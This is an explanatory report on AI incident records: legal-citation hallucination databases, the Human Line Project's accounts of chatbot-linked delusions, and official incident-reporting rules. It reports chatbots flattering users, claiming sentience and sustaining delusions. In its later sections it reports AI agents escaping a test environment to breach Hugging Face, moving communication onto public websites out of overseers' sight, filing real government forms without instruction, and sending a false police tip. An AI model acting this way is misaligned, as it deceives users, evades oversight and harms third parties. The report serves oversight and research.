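Much of the rise must come from wider use of AI. Researchers ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 randomly chosen federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged 1 percent of those from 2023, 10.5 percent from 2025 and 18 percent from early 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* (2026). The tenfold increase by 2025 probably explains only part of the fiftyfold rise. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations in each document and choose lesser-known cases, which are harder to check. Judges have probably become more suspicious too.

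The same caution applies to who appears on the list. In October 2025, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, traced the lawyers in 114 US entries for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025). Of the 129 firms and offices involved, 116 were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small practices may check their work less or have less help checking it. But without knowing how many AI-assisted filings small and large firms submit, one can't say that small ones make more mistakes per filing.

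### *Fletcher v. Experian*

The clearest official use of the list came on 18 February 2026 from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The judges had found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a lawyer's brief. She first told them she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and did not mention AI. The judges searched the case summaries on the free legal sites she named and found none of the quotations. When they asked her directly, she admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments. They concluded that AI had drafted most or all of the brief and fined her $2,500.

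Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod, who wrote the opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), cited Charlotin's database for 239 US cases of AI hallucinations in lawyers' filings and said the problem "is getting worse—not better".

A single total can't show a trend, but Elrod also listed 11 examples from trial courts within the circuit. One was from 2024, eight were from 2025 and two were from the first weeks of February 2026. That supports the judgment, though judges who are looking for fakes will find more of them. Elrod used Charlotin's number to support the point that no lawyer could still plead ignorance. It was not the reason for the fine, since the court already had the power to punish abuse of its process. It is still evidence of influence, because the court cited a national count that it had not compiled itself.

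In 2024 the Fifth Circuit had proposed a rule requiring everyone filing a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. Many of the 13 comments it received argued that lawyers already had a duty to be accurate. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead. In *Fletcher* it noted that the problem had grown since then, but it did not revive the proposal.

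### Courts that changed their rules

Other courts did write rules. On 28 May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration* (2026) required everyone who signs a filing to vouch that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Judges may impose penalties for filings that don't meet this requirement. In a later order, the Florida Supreme Court (2026) said it wanted a uniform approach across the state, where local courts had set different disclosure requirements.

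A columnist in the NY Daily Record (2026) thought the new wording "borders on absurd" because lawyers should obviously cite real cases. That is a fair point about lawyers, and a similar argument persuaded the Fifth Circuit. But the earlier Florida rule covered only lawyers, while the new one also binds people who represent themselves, according to LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule* (2026). Self-represented people account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Vaquill's count, and many of them may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Filers also make the promise whether or not they used AI, so a judge doesn't have to prove where a fake case came from.

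Connecticut's state judges now require filers to verify the citations and evidence that AI tools produce, and can end a case if a filer doesn't comply, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. In Pennsylvania, an advisory committee has proposed that filers certify they have checked AI-generated content. Comments closed on 24 November 2026, and the state's Supreme Court would have to approve the rule, according to Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026).

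The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, seems to have arrived at its rule on verifying citations through individual cases. In December 2025 it ordered one litigant to disclose any future use of generative AI and verify citations under penalty of perjury, according to an entry in Charlotin's database. In November 2026 it adopted a rule requiring everyone to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027 it can strike out documents, dismiss appeals or impose fines for violations.

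None of these rules clearly traces to Charlotin's list. The Florida court acted on its own motion and cited "the demonstrated risks of generative AI", and the Pennsylvania committee wanted to warn filers about fabricated information. Henderson's report on the Tenth Circuit's rule mentions Charlotin's findings as background, not as the court's reason. The courts probably acted on what their own judges were seeing. The Fifth Circuit, which cited the list, still has no rule of this kind.

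### One man's judgment

Charlotin decides which cases go into the database, working partly from tips by other lawyers and academics, whom he credits. His standard for inclusion isn't perfectly consistent. For example, one entry concerns a litigant in Manchester in 2023, though he notes that it is unclear whether any court made a formal decision.

Charlotin also makes clerical mistakes, though apparently few. Pfefferkorn began with 117 entries and removed three, because one was a duplicate and two involved people representing themselves. Among 50 entries for 3 to 15 December 2025, the Florida case *Russell v. Mells* appears twice under the same date, and one tool field reads "Federally Lawyer". Counting the fakes within a case is harder. For *Mata*, Charlotin's error field lists ten fabricated items and his summary mentions at least six non-existent decisions, while Elrod counted seven.

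Mistaken attribution to AI is potentially more serious. People cited nonexistent cases before chatbots, and Liu and colleagues point to a 2009 court order that discusses one. An "Implied" entry could therefore record a human error. In one entry in the December sample, the alleged user is a judge. Critics of a Scottish employment tribunal's decision claimed that AI had made up quotations in it. The tribunal corrected the text and denied that AI was responsible, attributing the error to correspondence between the judge and a colleague. Charlotin kept the entry with the warning "Alleged AI Use" and commented that the explanation "raises more questions than it answers". The label makes clear that AI use is only alleged, but anyone who counts the rows without reading them will include this judge among the users of AI.

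The list also consists mostly of cases from English-language courts. The United States accounts for 68 percent of it, and 46 of the 50 December entries come from courts that work in English, with two from France and one each from Argentina and Israel. American courts may well have the most fake citations, but they also publish many decisions online, where Charlotin's correspondents can find them. The British barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker for the UK, which reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October 2026, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

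In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a reflection on three years of hallucinated cases, compared Charlotin's US figures with those of the two main American legal publishers. Charlotin had 1,058 cases, Lexis 889 and Westlaw 797. Most of the gap came from state courts, where he had about 340 cases to Lexis's 216 and Westlaw's 152. One researcher with a network of correspondents had found more cases than either company had labelled, although his standard for including them may also be looser. The library's main caveat applies to all three counts: "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught".

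Charlotin also sells a citation checker, PelAIkan, which he advertises on the database's page. It checks three documents a month for free and has paid plans, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). A long list of cases is good publicity for the product, so he has some incentive to include doubtful ones. But Pfefferkorn's check gives little reason to think he inflates the list, and readers can look up most of the rulings themselves. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free alternatives to his checker from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records.

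If Charlotin lost interest, someone else would have to do the daily work, but the database could continue more easily than OSVDB did when its leaders lost interest. His licence lets anyone reuse the data if they credit him, and Liu and colleagues have already merged it with their own.

### Why courts took it up so quickly

The Fifth Circuit cited the database about nine months after the press first covered it. The #NotMyDebt campaigners waited nearly three years for the Australian government to give up averaging, and the hackers waited about five years for Microsoft to put security first.

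Charlotin's work was easier because a judge had already noticed each false citation, usually heard the filer's explanation and written a public ruling. Elrod could read the decisions behind the figure instead of trusting an anonymous complainant or a newspaper. The editors of the AI Incident Database, by contrast, often have to work out from press reports what happened and when.

Fake citations also harm judges, because they waste judges' time and can end up in their opinions. Lawyers risk fines and their reputations. Judges and lawyers therefore wanted a record of these cases, and they could act on it without asking a company to change its product or waiting for a new law, since courts can already punish lawyers who mislead them.

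The same arrangement leaves out people whose trouble with AI never reaches a judge. If a chatbot tells a tenant that an invented deadline has passed, the tenant may drop a valid claim against the landlord. No court will rule on the matter, so Charlotin will have nothing to list.

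## The Human Line Project and records of delusions linked to chatbots

Since the spring of 2025, the Human Line Project, a support group based in Quebec, has collected accounts of chatbots convincing people that the chatbot is alive, or that the two of them have made a great discovery. Judges and regulators may never hear of such episodes. Many of them involve delusions, which are fixed beliefs held despite evidence against them. Journalists often speak of "AI psychosis", but *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the psychiatric literature, notes that the term is a description and not an established diagnosis.

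### From one family to 414 cases

In March 2025 a relative of Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old business coach, emailed the family to say he had used ChatGPT to build a conscious AI that could love. Within a week he had cut off everyone except Brisson. Police found that he had apparently not eaten or slept for days and took him to a psychiatric hospital. *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025) reports that he was well educated and had no history of mental illness.

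Brisson looked for help and found very little. He wrote two questionnaires and sent them to people who had posted about AI delusions, mostly on Reddit. Ten replied in the first week, and six of them described a hospitalisation or a death. Accounts differ on how many people he contacted, which partly determines how alarming that result is. He told NPR it was probably 25, in a report Michigan Public carried as *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), while Patriquin gives more than 100. The six serious cases were therefore either about a quarter of the people he contacted or at most 6 percent. He had written only to people who had already described a problem in public.

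One of them was Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from Ontario. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT a question about pi, and over three weeks he came to believe that he and the chatbot had invented mathematics that could break encryption. He warned government authorities in Canada and the United States. He began to doubt the discovery when nobody answered, and eventually stopped believing in it when Google's chatbot Gemini told him it wasn't possible. Brooks helped found the support group, told his story to the *New York Times*, and became the Human Line Project's first employee that autumn.

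The group began as a chat between a handful of people on Reddit and moved to Discord, a group chat platform, when the Reddit chat became unwieldy. It had about two dozen active members in July 2025 and nearly 200 by November, according to Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*. NPR still counted about 200 in January 2026. An AFP report in Daily Sabah later put the figure at 300, and The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* put it at about 400.

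The group counts cases separately from members. It had documented more than 240 cases by late November 2025. The latest published total, which the BBC reported at the beginning of May 2026, is 414 cases from 31 countries, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*. Staff and volunteers find cases by reading Reddit and other forums and sending out questionnaires, and people can also fill in a form on the group's website. The total therefore seems to count people's reports, not diagnoses.

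People also find the Human Line Project through news coverage. According to the Pulitzer Center, one man who had become severely unwell while talking to Grok, xAI's chatbot, came across an article about Brisson months after he recovered. Like the #NotMyDebt volunteers, the group also helps the people whose stories it collects, referring them to counsellors, lawyers, journalists and researchers.

### What the questionnaires contain

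*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of the group's record. The team, mostly at King's College London, analysed forms that people had submitted on the group's website between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026. Of 237 responses, they discarded 52 that were duplicates, were empty or had too little detail to use. That left 95 accounts by people describing themselves and 90 by relatives, partners and friends.

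The form for relatives had 13 questions, which covered the person's age and country, the chatbot, whether the person had called the AI conscious or alive, and whether they had withdrawn from other people. One question asked how the person's behaviour had changed "after connecting with the AI", which assumes that it had. The respondent then ticked harms from a list that included anxiety, arrest, divorce and death. None of the questions asked for a medical record or a chat log.

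Pairs of clinicians at King's read each account and rated what it described, and a third clinician settled disagreements. They could judge whether an account sounded like a delusion, but the researchers could not contact anyone to check whether it was true because the Human Line Project had removed names and contact details before sharing the data.

Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts. In 50 of those, the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Thirty-nine accounts mentioned admission to hospital and 31 the loss of a job. Four, all from relatives or friends, mentioned a death by suicide. The ratings are somewhat uncertain, because the paired clinicians agreed in only 71 percent of accounts on whether a delusion was present.

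The two kinds of account differ so much that the combined figures can mislead:

| Feature of the account | People describing themselves (95) | Relatives, partners and friends (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions clearly present | 48% | 62% |
| Loss of insight (not recognising that one is unwell) | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Suspected first episode of a new mental illness | 32% | 59% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |

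People in the middle of a delusion often can't recognise it, so relatives may be the better witnesses to it. But relatives may also be more likely to write in about the worst cases. Their form asked directly about isolation, which probably raised the figure for it.

The last row, on previous mental illness, matters most for the argument over causes. The form for relatives did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so the 9 percent includes only cases where a relative happened to mention one. The combined figure of 32 percent is almost certainly too low, since more than half of the people who were asked had a previous mental illness.

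Morrin and colleagues also noticed that the harms mostly began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI had admitted that an update to its model GPT-4o made it excessively sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. The timing is weak evidence that the model was responsible, because fewer than half of the accounts gave a date, and the form opened in August 2025, when people would naturally have reported recent events.

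### What the chat logs add

Unlike questionnaires, which depend on memory, chat logs preserve what the user and the chatbot wrote at the time. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, 391,562 messages in total. The Human Line Project provided much of the data, according to The Logic (2026). It shared the logs with its members' consent and with identifying details removed. Journalists had investigated some of the cases and corroborated the events.

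There were too many messages to read closely, so the researchers drew up 28 categories and had a language model label every message. They checked 560 labels by hand, and the model matched the majority of the human raters 78 percent of the time. By these labels, users expressed delusional beliefs in 15.5 percent of their messages. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 percent. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56 percent of those cases.

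After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have become romantic. Moore and colleagues say they can show only correlations.

The researchers also left out logs without signs of delusion, so they had no comparison group. Chatbots may flatter many unharmed users as much as they flattered these 19 participants. Most participants gave no demographic details, and the researchers had no clinical diagnoses. OpenAI supported the work with a gift and free use of its models, and Google also gave credits.

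In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, much the same team (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from 19 people, apparently the same ones, to estimate how much a delusional message from the user or the chatbot raises the odds of another. In their model, a message's influence starts at full strength and fades by a fixed proportion with each turn. At full strength, a delusional message from the user multiplies the odds that the chatbot will endorse a delusion by almost 300, but half of that influence (measured on the logarithm of the odds) is gone in less than half a turn. A delusional message from the chatbot multiplies the odds of a delusional message from the user by only about 3.5, but its influence fades more slowly and is the stronger of the two after about two turns. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasts longer still.

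So users tended to set off the sharp rises, and chatbots kept the delusion going. A model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user fitted the logs much worse. This counts against the view that chatbots merely echo people who would have become equally deluded anyway, but doesn't prove it wrong. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they measured which messages came first, and that something outside the conversation, such as lost sleep or a manic episode already under way, could drive both the user's messages and the chatbot's. An experiment that varied the chatbot's behaviour would settle the matter, but researchers would have to try to induce delusions in participants.

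### How common it is, and who was already ill

The Human Line Project has no count of people who used chatbots heavily and stayed well, so its records cannot be used to calculate the rate of delusions among heavy users. People who still believe their delusions enter the record only if a relative reports them, and those who live alone may have nobody to do so. Brooks told Dupré that he gets as many emails from people who insist they were never deluded as from people who have recovered. More than two thirds of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed came from North America.

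Hospital records are also incomplete, but they show how many patients were treated, so a rate can be calculated. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013 percent, whose chatbot use had worsened a psychosis. This is probably an undercount because it includes only patients whose clinicians mentioned AI in their notes.

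The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Although 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, most had already taken psychiatric medication or received outpatient treatment for something else. The three previously healthy patients make up 11 percent of the group, while Morrin and colleagues recorded a suspected first mental illness in 45 percent of their accounts. The difference may arise because families don't always know of earlier symptoms and because people most want to report a healthy person's sudden breakdown.

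Such breakdowns seem to happen. Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describes a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. During eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he became convinced that he could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, report a first episode of psychosis, also during immersive chatbot use, but note that several existing risk factors may have contributed. Mania and psychosis often begin in early adulthood anyway, so single cases can't show whether someone would have become ill without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

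OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people, over a thousand times the Human Line Project's total. NPR could not verify OpenAI's figure, which includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT. Bergson and colleagues wrote that their 0.013 percent "converges" with OpenAI's number, but theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of all users in a single week.

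The best reply to these objections is that an early warning doesn't require knowing how common the harm is. Morrin and colleagues present their results as "preliminary signal detection", a term from drug safety, where doctors report suspected side effects before anyone knows how many patients have them. Thirty-nine accounts of hospital admission are reason enough to test how chatbots behave in long conversations. The logs give a more direct reason, since a chatbot that tells a user he has awakened its soul is misleading him, however rarely this leads to harm.

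Choosing a remedy requires knowing how often chatbot conversations lead to harm. ChatGPT appears in 68 percent of the accounts, but that may only reflect its popularity. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, so a blanket ban on emotional conversations could hurt some people. They want companies to give independent researchers anonymised data on harmful and borderline conversations. Only the companies can count the people who had similar conversations and came to no harm.

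### Lawsuits, regulators and product changes

The Human Line Project's influence is easiest to trace in the courts. On 6 November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project, a nonprofit in Washington, and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had caused dependency, delusions and suicides. Brisson had contacted Meetali Jain, the Tech Justice Law Project's director, in March 2025. She was already suing Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old boy, so the group did not give her the idea of suing. According to Patriquin, Brooks was among the people the group referred to her, and he became a plaintiff in one of the seven lawsuits.

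OpenAI called the cases "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world help. More suits have followed, including one in September 2026 in which a Californian accused the company of reinforcing his religious delusions during a manic episode that preceded a suicide attempt (Prada, 2026, *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus*). That suit resembles the group's cases, but this doesn't show that the group had a part in it.

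The evidence that the Human Line Project influenced governments is weaker. In December 2025, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The group had by then talked to lawmakers in the United States and Canada, but newspapers had also covered such cases for months. Florida's complaint of June 2026 and that year's inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also came after the group's record, but the timing alone does not show that the record influenced them. The commission also had its own source of information, because consumers had complained to it directly about chatbots.

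The group is very unlikely to have prompted OpenAI's first response, because the company acknowledged GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, about a month after Brisson sent his first questionnaires. In August, OpenAI described changes that would make ChatGPT more empathetic, refer users to crisis lines and pass conversations to human reviewers when someone risked physical harm. Moore and colleagues link that step to media coverage of teenagers' suicides. OpenAI published the 0.07 percent estimate in October, after more press reports and litigation. The group may have contributed indirectly, since it had helped some of its members speak to the press.

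Brisson told AFP that new cases kept appearing despite OpenAI's changes, and that more of them now involved Grok. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusions in conversations with the later GPT-5. More recent simulations cited by Bergson and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 Instant challenges delusional ideas more often than GPT-4o did.

An official record of these harms may depend more on journalists than on the Human Line Project. The BBC found 14 people who said they had experienced delusions after using AI, some of whom had joined the project. One of the 14, Adam Hourican of Northern Ireland, had armed himself against imaginary attackers after long conversations with Grok. The OECD's news-based incident monitor lists his case as *AI Chatbot Grok Induces Delusions and Dangerous Behavior in User* (2026). Project members who never speak to a reporter are unlikely to appear in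 the monitor.

### A record with a lawsuit attached

Brisson told The Hustle that his first reaction to these cases was "this is the next mass tort", meaning that many people would sue the same companies. His group aims to force companies to change by showing the harm they do, and expects the change to start in the courts. Brooks works for the group, moderates its meetings and is suing OpenAI. A person who hopes for damages has a reason to emphasise the chatbot and play down an earlier illness. Some relatives may have other motives, since 11 of the accounts mention a divorce and five the loss of child custody.

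None of this makes the accounts false, and there are some protections. Brisson co-wrote the King's paper, but he declared no payment for his role at the group, and the King's researchers coded the accounts without him. The group received no fee for the data. The logs offer better protection because people wrote most of those messages before they thought of suing anyone, though they could still choose which logs to donate. OpenAI has the opposite interest. It has funded the Stanford-led work and other research by two of the King's authors, who disclosed this.

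### Privacy and the volunteers

The group asks for people's names and holds details of psychiatric admissions, arrests and failed marriages. Almost half of the accounts in the King's study came from someone other than the person described, who may not know the account exists. The researchers keep the written answers private. The Stanford-led team removed identifying details from the logs before analysing them and will not publish them in full. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent outsiders from checking the cases as they could check a court ruling.

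Publicity can undo these precautions. Brisson's relative knows about the project and is proud that his story inspired it. Patriquin described him only as a family member, but a later profile gave his exact relationship to Brisson, approximate age, marital status and occupation. Anyone who knows the family could probably identify him.

Most of the moderators went through a delusion or lost a partner to one. One of them, who goes by Dex, is divorcing his wife, who believed she was speaking to spirits through ChatGPT. He has exchanged messages at night with a mother sitting at the top of the stairs while her son screamed in the basement. Some members are always online, and the group holds four video meetings a week. It tells members that it can't replace professional therapy.

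Early on, people in crisis sometimes joined the group and posted long, often AI-written messages about their delusions. Moderators now interview applicants by video first. They also gave families a separate channel, because it can be painful to hear a stranger speak fondly of a chatbot when one's own spouse is caught up in the same belief. When members relapse, moderators contact them to say they can come back. Brooks says that religious and conspiratorial delusions are harder to break than scientific ones, which can be proved wrong.

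By November 2025 Brisson and his vice-president, Benjamin Dorey, had put $65,000 of their savings into the project and expected to spend another $350,000 over the following year. Brisson later told The Hustle that he could keep it going for about another year and a half without other income. If the group closed, the universities would still have their anonymised copies, but someone would have to decide what to do with the originals, which include people's names.

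## Official AI incident reporting rules and who may report

People can write to the Human Line Project if a chatbot encouraged their delusions, but few official bodies collect such accounts. As of late 2026, government reporting rules mostly require AI companies to report incidents involving their own systems to the authorities. The European Union, California and New York have passed such laws, while the US federal government has issued voluntary guidance.

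### Four sets of rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires two groups to report "serious incidents". An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly led to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Hennis, 2026, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*). Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on welfare benefits, must report to a national regulator. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report to the EU's AI Office.

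Only the second duty is in force. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Until the rules apply, a company whose hiring program wrongly rejects disabled applicants does not have to report it under the Act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

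- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test meant to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm must also occur in one of a few listed ways, such as through a cyberattack or help with making a weapon.

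New York's RAISE Act similarly covers critical harms from frontier models, which it defines by the money and computing power needed to train them, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). The act's duties begin in January 2027. It also creates an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law.

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report |
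|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider | 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | National regulator |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Developer | Similar, from 2 to 15 days | AI Office |
| California | Developer | 15 days after discovery, 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services |
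| New York | Developer | 72 hours | DIGIT |
| US federal guidance | Developer or tester, voluntarily | None that binds | NIST, NSA and CISA |

The public sees little of what is reported. EU regulators do not have to publish the reports they receive. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, though from 2027 its emergency office must publish an annual summary without names. The federal guidance recommends sharing information publicly but leaves the decision to the company.

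California is the most open to outsiders, because its emergency office must also accept reports from members of the public, but the incidents they report must still meet the state's very high threshold. In the EU, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national regulator. Alleging a breach of the law is harder for someone who doesn't know how the system works than filing an incident report, which only describes what happened. Under the federal guidance, companies should open a channel for affected third parties, so an outsider would report to the company, much as someone who finds a flaw does now. New York's reporting procedure centres on developers.

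### Control incidents and near misses

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. Its ten practices range from limiting what an agent can access to notifying the government when something goes wrong.

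The paper defines a "control incident" as a significant action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits or oversight, and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed it to take. The operator may have only implied those limits.

Under the paper's definitions, if an agent practising bookkeeping on an invented company's accounts sends a payment from a real account, that is a control incident, because the AI system is the source of the trouble. If the agent was following a payment order that a fraudster had hidden in an invoice, the payment is an instructed action and not a control incident. It might still be a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, for example if an agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone telling it to.

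If a monitor had stopped the payment just in time, the event would be a near miss, which the guidance defines as an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. In the AI Incident Database (AIID), a near miss is an event in which somebody was nearly harmed, as when Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights. Whether those events would be near misses under the guidance depends on whether the operator nearly lost control of the cars' software.

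The guidance does not yet say how bad an action must be to count as "significant". The agencies leave a shared severity scale to future work and say each organisation should set its own criteria. Two laboratories could therefore experience the same events and report different numbers of incidents. Bug bounties have the same weakness, because the company decides which flaws count.

The NSA's press release adds to the confusion by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" that fall outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). An agent that oversteps a limit inside a sealed test fits the guidance's definition but probably not the press release's. A security team that read only the press release would report fewer incidents, omitting many of the early warnings that the guidance is meant to collect.

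### The Hugging Face breach and the visa forms

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was using in a security evaluation left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy think tank GovAI, OpenAI and others investigated voluntarily and drew practical lessons, but the limited scope of their work left important questions open. Other developers then looked for similar incidents among their own agents and quickly found some that nobody had noticed or disclosed.

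California officials said this incident did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, although it looks like the kind of event that governments wrote reporting laws to catch. The wording of SB 53 suggests why. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The remaining category of reportable incident requires the model to deceive its own developer, which breaking into another company's computers does not necessarily involve.

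OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. But EU law does not require an independent outside investigation, nor does it require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Although the EU's reporting threshold is lower, a report filed there may not help another laboratory prevent the same failure.

A second OpenAI event fell below even the EU's reporting threshold. On 5 September the company confirmed a Reuters report that its agents had written to several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, and used them as a message board. Reuters also reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Hennis concluded that the episode met none of the four outcomes in the AI Act. His reading is convincing, though it is not a regulator's ruling. OpenAI said the industry did "not yet have a clear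 standard" for reporting misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic test of a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy did not load, the model submitted the form on the State Department's real website, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic reported the episode to the government and published it in October, along with other unintended actions by its models.

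Nobody had instructed the model to use the real site, so the incident fits the federal definition of a control incident well. It falls far short of California's threshold and probably involves none of the EU's four outcomes. The only rules that clearly cover it are therefore voluntary, and the agencies published them about a week after the company's disclosure.

That disclosure prompted a stricter federal response. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up that autumn, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. Unlike the guidance, the task force also covers breaches and jailbreaks in which people make a model misbehave.

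A company can report an incident "immediately" only after noticing it. In another case that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and notified the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. If the event qualified under California's rule, the 15 days would have started only in late September, so the company could have reported it on time even though the police had received the false tip in July. All the legal deadlines in the table start once the company knows of an incident, so they do little to make companies look for incidents, and those with poor monitoring have fewer to report.

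The false tip would also fit a volunteer database better than the visa forms would. It could have made someone a suspect, so it is a near miss by the AIID's definition as well as a probable control incident. Most events do not meet both definitions.

### Which harms the official definitions leave out

In the AIID's incident 1697, the licence-plate readers worked as the Californian police officer directed, so his misuse of them was not a control incident. Nor were the deepfakes of schoolgirls in New Jersey, which somebody made deliberately. Rebecca Green's case differs because nobody told the AI scribe to write in her medical notes that she took drugs. But this was only an error in the scribe's work. It did not compromise any limit that its operator had set, unless an implied instruction to be accurate counts, and counting that would make every chatbot error a control incident.

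Paeth and colleagues define AI incidents as "harm events to individuals and society", which covers all of these. The control-incident definition covers almost none of them because it is limited to what an AI agent did against its operator's wishes. Volunteers mostly record what happened to people, often when the operator, such as the government in Robodebt, got what it wanted.

California's law also leaves out most of the harms described in earlier sections. Robodebt, for example, used no frontier model. The Human Line Project's accounts do involve frontier models, and a few mention a suicide. But these deaths would be hard to fit under the "loss of control" category, because a chatbot that flatters a user who is becoming ill has hardly escaped its developer's control in the usual sense.

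The EU's definition of a serious incident comes closest to the volunteers' idea of harm. It includes a single death or serious illness and breaches of fundamental rights, even when the link to the AI system is indirect. A hospital admission after months of delusional chatbot conversations could therefore be a serious incident for a general-purpose model's developer. The developer would still have to learn of the case and accept that its model played a part, which OpenAI is disputing in court. The high-risk rules will eventually cover AI systems that decide on welfare benefits. They might still miss a scheme like Robodebt, because its income averaging was a fixed rule written entirely by people, which the AI Act does not treat as AI.

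Official rules also don't easily catch harms that become serious only when added up across many users. A serious incident must have an outcome that somebody can link to an AI system, and one teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot may not look serious enough to count. Volunteer databases have the same problem, and official rules would not fill this gap even if everyone obeyed them.

The federal agencies are also working on harms to people, but with different priorities. NIST's *AI Incident Management* slides, from a May 2026 workshop, describe two strands of planned work, one on attacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction. The second would focus on harm "particularly to national security and public safety", so a false drug history or a wrongful debt is unlikely to be a high priority.

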